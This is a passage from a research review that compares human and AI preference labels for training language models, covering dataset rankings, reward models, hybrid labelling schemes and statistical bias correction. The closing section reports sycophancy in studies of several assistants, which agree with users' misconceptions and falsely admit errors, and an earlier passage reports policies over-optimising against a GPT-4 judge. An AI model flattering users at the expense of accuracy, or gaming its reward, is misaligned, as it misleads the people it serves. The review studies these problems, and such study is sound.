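| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Synthetic | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
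| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

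UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, did best, raising truthfulness by up to 12.7 points and instruction following by up to 8.6. However, synthetic data leads only because of UltraFeedback and Nectar. The other three synthetic datasets average 57.1 and the four human datasets other than Chatbot Arena average 57.3, both close to the SFT model's 56.8.

The two Chatbot Arena datasets, which record volunteers' votes between chatbots, come last because of their safety scores. The volunteers had no instructions to reward safety, and Ivison and colleagues infer that they tend to prefer more toxic answers. The votes may also reflect a dislike of refusals, which would lower the score on the refusal test. If the average leaves out safety, the 2023 dataset rises from thirteenth place to fourth, ahead of every other human dataset.

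### What else differs between the datasets

The two AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to isolating the effect of who labelled the data. Training on GPT-4's labels gave scores 0.7 points higher on average than training on human labels, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels. The largest gap was 1.8 points on instruction following, where GPT-4 judges two of the three benchmarks. When people judged the outputs in AlpacaFarm's own experiment, training on human labels gave better results.

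The format of the labels matters about as much. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores gave a policy 0.7 points better than choosing by the overall score. HelpSteer, in which people rated separate qualities, matched HH-RLHF with a seventeenth as many pairs.

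In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), labellers' separate ratings of two responses conflicted with their direct ranking of the pair in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. Two random choices between the responses would conflict only half the time, so the figure presumably includes pairs with equal ratings. A dataset built from ratings may therefore record different preferences from one built from direct choices, even if the same people labelled both.

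For PRM800k, the researchers paired a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, so the labels record correctness and barely involve preference. Training on this dataset improved reasoning and coding but reduced truthfulness and instruction following.

The choice of prompts also affects the scores. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by prompt source and trained on each part separately. Training on about 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, gave a safety score of 87.5. Training on a similar number from Flan V2, a collection of language tasks, gave 91.3. GPT-4 had labelled both parts in the same way.

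The strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered less. UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models, of which GPT-4 had the highest average score and Falcon 40B the lowest. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest group of models gave an average of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the choice of preferred and rejected responses matters more than the quality of the responses.

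Dataset size is harder to separate from the amount of training, because three passes through 500,000 pairs involve about 50 times as many updates as three passes through 10,000. Cutting StackExchange to 60,908 pairs lowered truthfulness from 67.4 to 56.2, slightly below the SFT model. With 60,908 pairs each, UltraFeedback still averaged 61.0, ahead of Nectar (58.4), HH-RLHF (57.8) and StackExchange (56.7), so size doesn't explain its lead.

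The datasets ranked in the same order under PPO. The researchers trained reward models on those four datasets and on Chatbot Arena 2023, and the policies scored from 55.9 for Chatbot Arena to 62.2 for UltraFeedback. PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, far less than the difference between the best and worst datasets. But each PPO run took its prompts from its own dataset, so the policies were trained on different prompts as well as different labels.

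### Better reward models and similar policies

If labels affect the policy through the reward model, a better reward model should train a better policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this by enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, and by replacing its UltraFeedback training data with a mix of six datasets containing about 260,000 pairs. They ran PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts with each reward model. RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, measures how often a reward model ranks responses correctly.

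| Reward model | RewardBench | Maths, best-of-16 | Maths, PPO | All skills, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The mix raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. That loss is uncertain, since another PPO run with the same set-up as the first row averaged 61.7 instead of 62.2. The only clear gain was in mathematics and came from using the larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone.

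The two 70-billion-parameter reward models were about equally good at picking correct solutions from 16 attempts by the SFT model, which solved 46% of the problems without this selection. The policies trained against them with PPO scored 6.5 points apart. Best-of-16 diverges from the SFT model by at most 1.8 nats, so it tests a reward model only on fairly ordinary responses. PPO can move much further, to responses on which the two reward models may have disagreed more.

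Ivison and colleagues also did not normalise the reward scores, though they report that PPO coped well with different ranges. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones, because lower values hurt the policy much more when the reward model was small. They did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

Benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge were a misleading measure of over-optimisation here, because GPT-4 had also supplied the labels. When the researchers extended PPO to three passes through the prompts, the win rate on the GPT-4-judged AlpacaEval 2 kept rising. Scores for obeying checkable instructions peaked halfway through the first pass, and mathematics scores peaked at the end of that pass. Lowering the KL coefficient also raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and reduced mathematics scores.

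*RewardBench 2* reports the same levelling-off in the PPO runs with 17 reward models described earlier. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. PPO with any decent reward model raised that average to about 60, roughly what DPO reached on the same preference data. Best-of-16 results still depended on reward-model quality, and their correlation with the reward models' benchmark scores was 0.87 across 113 models.

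Two kinds of mismatch sharply lowered the PPO results. One was the difference in starting point mentioned earlier, and lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close that gap. The other was between the reward model's training prompts and the prompts used in PPO. Reward models trained only on Skywork, a set of 80,000 pairs drawn from existing datasets, did badly when PPO used prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. However, among reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, the best one trained on Skywork had scored higher on the benchmark (66.7) than the best one trained on Tulu data (63.5).

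A fixed recipe therefore isn't neutral between datasets. If PPO always uses one set of prompts, a reward model trained on those prompts has an advantage unrelated to who labelled them. Letting each dataset supply its own prompts, as Ivison and colleagues did in their main comparison, removes that advantage but means the policy trains on different prompts each time. The choice of prompts can have a large effect. In a later test on a policy built from Llama 3, adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9, with the same 70-billion-parameter reward model. On the Llama 2 policy, the same change lowered it by only 0.4 points.

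### Better labels or better examples

Policies trained on AI labels usually improve on the SFT model, but the improvement depends on how good the SFT model was. In popular open datasets, GPT-3.5 often wrote the example answers for fine-tuning, while the stronger GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether GPT-4's labels did more than make up for weak example answers.

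The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT to train several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. Fine-tuning on 10% of the examples produced a model almost as good as fine-tuning on all of them. The runs with AI labels therefore used 10% of the instructions for fine-tuning and the other 90% for DPO.

| Example answers | Preference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
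| GPT-3.5, all instructions | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% | GPT-4, 90% | Often over 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4, all instructions | None | As good as the row above, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% | GPT-4, 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4's answers alone |

The results are win rates against Davinci003 on AlpacaFarm's 805 test instructions, as judged by GPT-4. Llama 7B, an exception to the second row, gained little from the labels. The results were similar when the experiment was repeated with Anthropic's Claude as example-writer, labeller and judge.

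The design favoured the labels because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied them and judged the policies. If GPT-4 favours text in its own style, as AlpacaFarm's simulated labellers did, the GPT-4 examples also benefited, since a policy that copies GPT-4's answers would have an advantage. No people judged the policies, so the experiment can't distinguish better answers from more GPT-4-like ones.

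The make-up of the pairs may explain part of the result. Each pair contained one response from the example-writing model and one from the fine-tuned policy, because this worked better than using two responses from the policy. When GPT-4 wrote the examples, it usually chose between its own answer and one from a much smaller model. It probably preferred its own answer in most pairs, and a policy learns little from such labels that it would not learn by copying GPT-4 directly.

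Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a simulation with 100 possible responses. A teacher's responses ranked around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Training the student to copy 500,000 of the teacher's responses produced a higher average reward than training it on error-free preference labels for 500,000 pairs of its own responses.

Labels on a weak policy's responses cannot reveal good responses that it never writes. If the student writes an excellent response one time in a million, and that response scores one point above the rest, the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 22,000 but still writes it only 2% of the time. The reward model would also have to learn to recognise the response from about one example in 500,000 pairs. This fits the runs with GPT-3.5 examples, where no pair contained a GPT-4 answer. It fits the runs with GPT-4 examples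 less well, because every pair contained one.

The base model affected the win rate much more than the source of the responses did. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on labelled pairs of their own responses and of each other's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral's was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the 2.6-point differences could be due to chance, but the gap of more than 23 points between models trained on the same pairs is too large for that. A dataset's score under a fixed recipe may therefore depend as much on the model trained on it as on its labels.

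The researchers warn against extending their conclusion to human labels. A person may write a short or poorly informed answer but still recognise a better one, so human preferences can add something that human-written examples lack. A strong language model can write good answers with little compute, and comparing two long responses may take it more compute than writing one.

In Google's experiments, the policy trained with human labels and the policy trained with PaLM 2's labels started from the same SFT model. Weak examples in the SFT data could have widened both policies' lead over that model, but they don't explain why the two policies tied.

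### One labeller and different pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts and the labeller fixed and varied which two responses went into each pair. Thirty open-weight models each wrote a response to every UltraFeedback prompt. The labeller, Qwen 3 235B, is an open-weight model that the researchers chose after comparing several judges. It scored responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions.

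The judge gave no reasoning, and the researchers averaged its possible scores, weighted by probability, as Lee and colleagues did in Google's direct scoring. They labeled the response with the higher average over the four qualities as preferred. They then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on the pairs with DPO and separately trained a reward model from the same starting point. The last two columns give the gain in points over that starting point, for the policies on four benchmarks and for the reward models on RewardBench 2.

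| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs and labels | 4 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| UltraFeedback's rule: best of four, with another of the four | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two that a reward model predicts to be good | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One predicted to be good, one predicted to be bad | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
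| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B always preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The first two rows have almost the same results, although one used GPT-4 as the labeller and response-writing models from 2023, and the other used newer models for both. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise, so the newer models made no detectable difference. A gain from changing the labeller or the response-writers could still have cancelled a loss from changing the other. Changing how the pairs were chosen, with the labeller fixed, made a difference of up to ten points between rows.

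Pairs with a large difference in quality are easier to label correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks the better response 55% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2, and 95% of the time when it is 3. If every pair in a dataset had the same gap, each label would carry about 0.007 bits of information about which response is better at a gap of 0.2, and 0.71 bits at a gap of 3. Competent labellers will agree on most pairs with a large gap, so the choice of labeller should matter less there. A dataset of close pairs would be a harder test of the difference between human and model labellers.

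In the last row, the most extreme case, nobody compared the responses. The rule assumes that the larger model's answer is better, yet the policy scored highest. Much of its lead comes from a gain of 31.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks it gained 7.7 points on average, against 8.3 for the policy trained on pairs of one predicted good and one predicted bad response. The pairs of larger-model and smaller-model answers trained a poor reward model, and they worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. The researchers attribute this to the lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models.

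So a dataset with no labeller can outscore one that GPT-4 labelled. This is the clearest reason not to treat a ranking of datasets as a ranking of labellers. It also suggests that UltraFeedback's lead over the human datasets may come partly from its mix of strong and weak response-writers, which would produce many pairs with a clear winner.

### The missing relabelling experiment

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains policies on the same pairs labelled both by people and by a current model. The closest is still Google's study, which used a labeller from 2023.

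*PrivacyAlign* (2026) also compares two rewards by training policies with the same algorithm, but both rewards rely on human labels. Several people compared two responses to each prompt and noted what private information each one leaked or what necessary information it left out. One reward came from a language model that read these notes while scoring new responses to the same prompt. The other came from a reward model trained on the notes for all the prompts. The comparison therefore concerns how to use people's judgements, not whether a model can replace them.

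Cost is not an obvious obstacle. At Lambert's estimated prices, labeling each of UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs once would cost at least about $61,000 with human labelers and less than about $610 with a model.

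## Combining human and model labels

People and language models make different errors, so a dataset with both kinds of label could be better than one with either alone. Simply pooling the two brought no gain in Google's experiment on summaries. Later researchers used human labels for more specific purposes, such as guiding the models that do most of the labelling, correcting the labels most likely to be wrong, or measuring how far a model's preferences differ from people's.

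### Human labels as examples for model labellers

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI gathered 40 million labelled pairs from over 40 public sources and used a much smaller set of human judgements to decide which labels to trust. They kept 26 million pairs and used them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

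1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Annotators use the description to check some of the pairs. They may search the web, have code run or consult a language model, but they make the final choice themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on the model-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
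4. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They take eight if the reward model chose wrongly. If it gave the right answer a probability of p, they take 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers combine repeated votes from each model, then combine the models.

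The second stage used no new human labels. The best reward model so far checked the existing label on each remaining pair. If it disagreed, the language models labelled the pair again, with human-labelled examples in the prompt; otherwise the label stayed the same. Another filter kept a pair if its label matched both the choice of a reward model trained only on human-verified labels and the choice of either the language models or the best reward model.

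People then judged samples of the results and agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those the models reversed. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering, people agreed with 71% and 60%, respectively.

Annotators fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and possibly far fewer. The team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs.

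### How much the people contributed

Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage without human guidance, using only language models and a reward model to filter the labels. The table gives average scores on reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds. A reward model trained on the same pairs with their original labels scored 72.2.

| Treatment of suspect pairs | Without human guidance | With human guidance |
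|---|---|---|
| Removed | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Label reversed, pair kept | 74.5 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added about 5 points when the researchers removed suspect pairs and 8.5 when they reversed the labels. Reversing labels helps only if most of them are wrong, so the process without human guidance was probably much worse at finding errors.

A smaller experiment on a single round gave the same ranking. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 over the initial reward model. But what the annotators had to work with made a large difference:

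| Annotators' resources | Gain over the initial reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| The same, with the model-written description | 1.1 |
| The same, with search engines, language models and other tools | 3.2 |

Unaided people therefore did little better than the language models. Their gain of 0.4 points is also smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points that already existed between the sets of pairs compared. Most of the benefit came from people who had help from models, so the "human" labels in this dataset are the joint work of people and models.

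Agreement with the human-verified labels followed a similar pattern. Language models alone agreed on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. Unaided people agreed on 81% and 76%, and language models with human guidance and retrieved examples agreed on 93% and 84%. This comparison favours methods that use models, because the people who produced the verified labels had also used models.

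The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs in an internal held-out set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labels in that set may be unusually easy to predict. Skywork's annotators followed a guideline for each pair instead of their own taste, and they discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. If the researchers built the test set the same way, it leaves out many pairs on which people differ. But the reward model still led GPT-4o, by 77.3% to 67.7%, on a public benchmark of votes from Chatbot Arena.

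### Policies trained on the combined labels

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models by reinforcement learning against old and new Skywork reward models. The scores are averages over four benchmarks that all use language models as judges.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
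| New, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new 8-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than an older one more than three times its size. It was also trained on far more data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from human guidance. Measuring that would require a policy trained against the reward model built without human guidance, and the paper reports none. The missing test matters because large gains on reward-model benchmarks had led to little or no gain in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs.

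### Sending likely errors to people

If a language model labels three pairs in four correctly, most human checks only confirm its choice. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) used a reward model to direct people to the likely errors. GPT-4o first labelled every pair. The researchers trained the reward model on those labels, then sorted the pairs by how much higher it scored GPT-4o's choice than the other response.

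A large positive gap means that the choice fits a pattern found throughout the labels. A gap near zero or below means that the pair has no clear pattern or contradicts a stronger one, and people label pairs from this doubtful region. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's labels from outside the region, and then the process repeats.

This method finds inconsistent errors better than consistent ones. If GPT-4o always favours the longer response, the reward model learns to do the same, and the biased labels get large positive gaps. People also check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, so the check would catch only a gross mismatch.

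Xu and colleagues ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset, then had the final reward model label the whole dataset. The human labels covered 6% of Anthropic's dialogue data, or about 9,700 pairs, and 7% of OpenAI's summary data, or about 6,500. The team used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained models' responses with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts per task.

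| Labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on likely errors | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row shows an important weakness in the design. Instead of using new annotators, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries), and used the results as the human answers throughout. Creating these answers therefore required the full set of human labels. Labels changed to agree with one reward model are also easier for another to learn, so a project with real annotators might need well over 6% or 7%.

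Reversing labels seems to have removed real errors, since it raised the win rate on dialogue by almost five points. It also accounts for much of the method's seven-point lead over the original human labels. The method's lead over the reversed labels is only 2.4 points on dialogue and 2.1 on summaries. These leads are about twice the sampling error of such a difference, and each figure appears to come from a single training run.

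Simple mixing can fail, as a further test that started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini shows. The full method raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Without human labels, accuracy reached 75.7%. It reached 75.8% when people labelled likely errors but the process was not repeated and doubtful AI labels were not removed, even though people had by then labelled a fifth of the pairs in use. Apparently, the remaining wrong labels outweighed the corrections.

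### Measuring the bias with a random sample

A different approach leaves the AI labels as they are and subtracts an estimate of their bias. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs of a detailed and a brief answer, AI labels favour the detailed one in 70% of pairs, while people would favour it in 60%. The standard error of the AI figure is about 0.5 percentage points. With a million pairs it would be 0.05 points, but the figure would still be close to 70%, because extra labels reduce the variance but not the bias.

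To estimate the bias, one draws another 400 pairs of the same kind at random and has both people and the AI label them. If the AI favours A in 280 pairs and people do so in 240, the AI's excess is 40/400, or 10 points. The corrected share is then

70% − (70% − 60%) = 60%.

The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this subtraction into the DPO loss:

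corrected loss = L(AI labels, large set) − [L(AI labels, human set) − L(human labels, human set)].

L is the average loss, and the human set contains the pairs that both people and the AI have labelled. When the two labels on a pair agree, that pair's terms in the brackets cancel. In the example, the expression in brackets equals −0.1d, where d is the reward gap between A and B, so subtracting it adds 0.1d to the loss. The slope of the loss changes from sigmoid(d) − 0.7 to sigmoid(d) − 0.6, which moves the minimum to d = 0.41.

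When the human and model labels on a pair disagree, the correction also makes that pair's contribution to the loss linear in the gap d, so it has no minimum. A network that memorised the pair could keep lowering the loss by widening the gap. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards and a limited class of policies, but a large network trained for many passes on a small human-labelled set might still do this.

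### When the AI labels are worth keeping

The corrected estimate is only as precise as the estimate of the bias, which depends on how often people and the AI disagree. An excess of 10 points can arise in different ways:

| AI picks A, people pick B | AI picks B, people pick A | Standard error, corrected | Standard error, 400 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
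| 20% | 10% | 2.7 points | 2.4 points |

In the first row, the AI labels make 400 human labels as informative as about 800. In the second row, using the human labels alone would be better.

Giving the AI labels less weight avoids that loss. The method is based on prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that adjusts the weight given to the predictions. In the second row, the best weight is about 0.37 and gives a standard error of 2.3 points, slightly lower than with human labels alone.

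Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward their corrected DPO policy loses relative to the best policy. It grows with three quantities, where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels and ν the rate of disagreement:

- √(1/N), the error from having finitely many AI labels
- √(ν/n), the error in the estimated bias
- √ν times the error in the weights that adjust for different response-writers

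Cutting disagreement to a quarter reduces the second term as much as collecting four times as many human labels. All three terms are divided by β, so a weaker KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee. The bound leaves out constants, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

The paper also presents a method that estimates the probability of winning directly, without the Bradley–Terry model. The proof that this method beats using human labels alone assumes that the AI's preferences converge to human preferences as the amount of data grows. A bias that stays at 10 points violates that assumption.

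### When the human sample does not match

The correction requires that the human labels represent the judgement one wants, that the comparisons are independent, and that the human-labelled set resembles the AI-labelled set. Xia and colleagues relax the last condition for cases where different models wrote the responses in the two sets. They give more weight to human-labelled pairs that the model behind the AI-labelled set would have been likely to produce, much as Ackermann and colleagues reweighted old labels for a new policy. The two models' responses must overlap enough to keep these weights bounded.

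The weights do not correct for differences between the prompts labelled by people and those labelled by the AI. Suppose half of the AI-labelled prompts are casual questions and half are coding requests, and the AI favours the detailed answer 70% of the time on both. People favour it 60% of the time on casual questions and 75% on coding requests. If people label only casual questions, the AI appears to favour detailed answers by 10 points too much. Subtracting 10 points everywhere gives the right rate for casual questions, but it lowers the rate for coding requests to 60%, which increases the error there from 5 points to 15.

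If coding requests make up a tenth of the human sample instead of half, a researcher can restore the balance by counting each coding request five times and each casual question 0.56 times, but the estimate of the AI's bias then relies heavily on a few pairs. If the sample contains no coding requests, the researcher cannot estimate the AI's bias on them by reweighting.

Human labels collected by Xu and colleagues' method would also distort the correction, because people label the pairs that the AI is most likely to get wrong. If the AI's figure is 30 points too high on those pairs, subtracting 30 from 70 gives 40%, far below the true 60%. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that earlier preferences don't affect which pairs are chosen next, though some recent extensions relax this assumption.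 A project that targets errors could therefore set aside a small random sample of pairs to measure the AI's bias.

### Tests of the correction

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in existing datasets to imitate an AI labeller, then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs. In another experiment, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the AI labeller and one with 30 billion stood in for human labellers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with little randomness in sampling.

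| Training | Summaries, random flips | Dialogue, random flips | Dialogue, two Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47.8% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| DPO on the mixed labels | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Corrected DPO | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| DPO with the true label on every pair | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The first two columns use random flips, so they don't test the correction of a systematic preference. Their results may also reflect the scale of the reward, since flipping 40% of labels and restoring a fifth shrinks the reward gap for a 90% preference from 2.20 to about 0.6. The correction restores the original gap, but a lower β might have recovered part of the difference.

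The third column is a better test because the errors come from the small model itself. Corrected DPO still scored almost seven points higher than DPO on the mixed labels. But no people took part, and the 30-billion-parameter model both supplied the "human" labels and judged the policies.

The experiments also lack a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with true labels. At a 40% error rate, each AI label carries about 0.03 bits of information about the true one, so the AI labels on the other four-fifths of the pairs would add only about 12% to the information in the true labels. A policy trained on the human labels alone might have done nearly as well as one trained on the corrected mixture.

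### Labels in open developers' datasets

Released datasets show where some open-model developers get their labels, though they may train their own models on other data. NVIDIA employed people to label HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used language models to label its Tülu 3 preference data, and Skywork used both human and model labels. Liu and colleagues report that language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs they collected.

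They also trained a separate reward model on each popular public dataset. The table lists each model's average over seven benchmarks, then its score on the benchmark of Chatbot Arena votes.

| Dataset | Labeller | Average | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B preference mix | Language models | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 63.6 | 61.5 |
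| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | People | 61.7 | 69.4 |

People labelled both HelpSteer datasets, but HelpSteer3 scores within a point of the two model-labelled datasets, while HelpSteer2 is well behind. Training on the Arena dataset gives the best predictions of further Arena votes but one of the weaker overall scores, so which dataset appears better can depend on the source of the benchmark's labels. Training on all the public datasets together gave a score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset, a preference mix for Ai2's OLMo 2 models.

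## Errors and tastes that each kind of labeller passes to the policy

Skywork's reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes had evidently learned some of the voters' tastes. For such a taste to change the policy's behaviour, it has to appear in the labels, the reward model has to learn it, and the policy has to find responses that exploit it. Most of the evidence covers only one or two of these steps.

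### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. All five assistants were trained on human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that human feedback caused the sycophancy.

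The researchers examined 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance of being preferred. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

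No feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. But if a reward model exactly learned a 56% preference for agreement, the best policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeing answer by 11.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then had a language model write one reply that agreed convincingly and another that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. When the alternative was a bare correction with no explanation, it chose the agreeing reply 95% of the time. That figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement, because the bare correction gave no reasons and the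 agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

Crowdworkers choosing between a reply that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came from being convinced by the agreeing reply rather than from enjoying flattery. This problem calls for better-informed labellers.

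Choosing the best of up to 32 responses with the Claude 2 reward model made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes about poets more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. Best-of-32 sampling keeps the KL divergence from the starting model below 2.5 nats, so it may have changed the model too little to produce the same effects.

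The researchers got clearer evidence by inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation, which led the same reward model to select less sycophantic responses. The reward model could apparently distinguish more truthful answers but did not always reward them. This still doesn't isolate the effect of the human labels, because the reward model had also learned from AI labels for harmlessness and the policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Researchers could isolate that effect by training two policies, one on the original labels and one on labels corrected for the preference for sycophantic responses.

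### When agreement is correct

Labellers who prefer agreement are not necessarily making an error, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three human-labelled datasets. A Gemini model judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated how strongly each response agreed with it. Each margin below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

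| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

This confirms the preference for agreement that the 2023 study found in HH-RLHF, but much of it is for agreeing with people who are right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most when a user's moral claim was wrong. The preference almost disappears in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time. The level of bias in human labels therefore depends on who the labellers are and what they are asked to judge.

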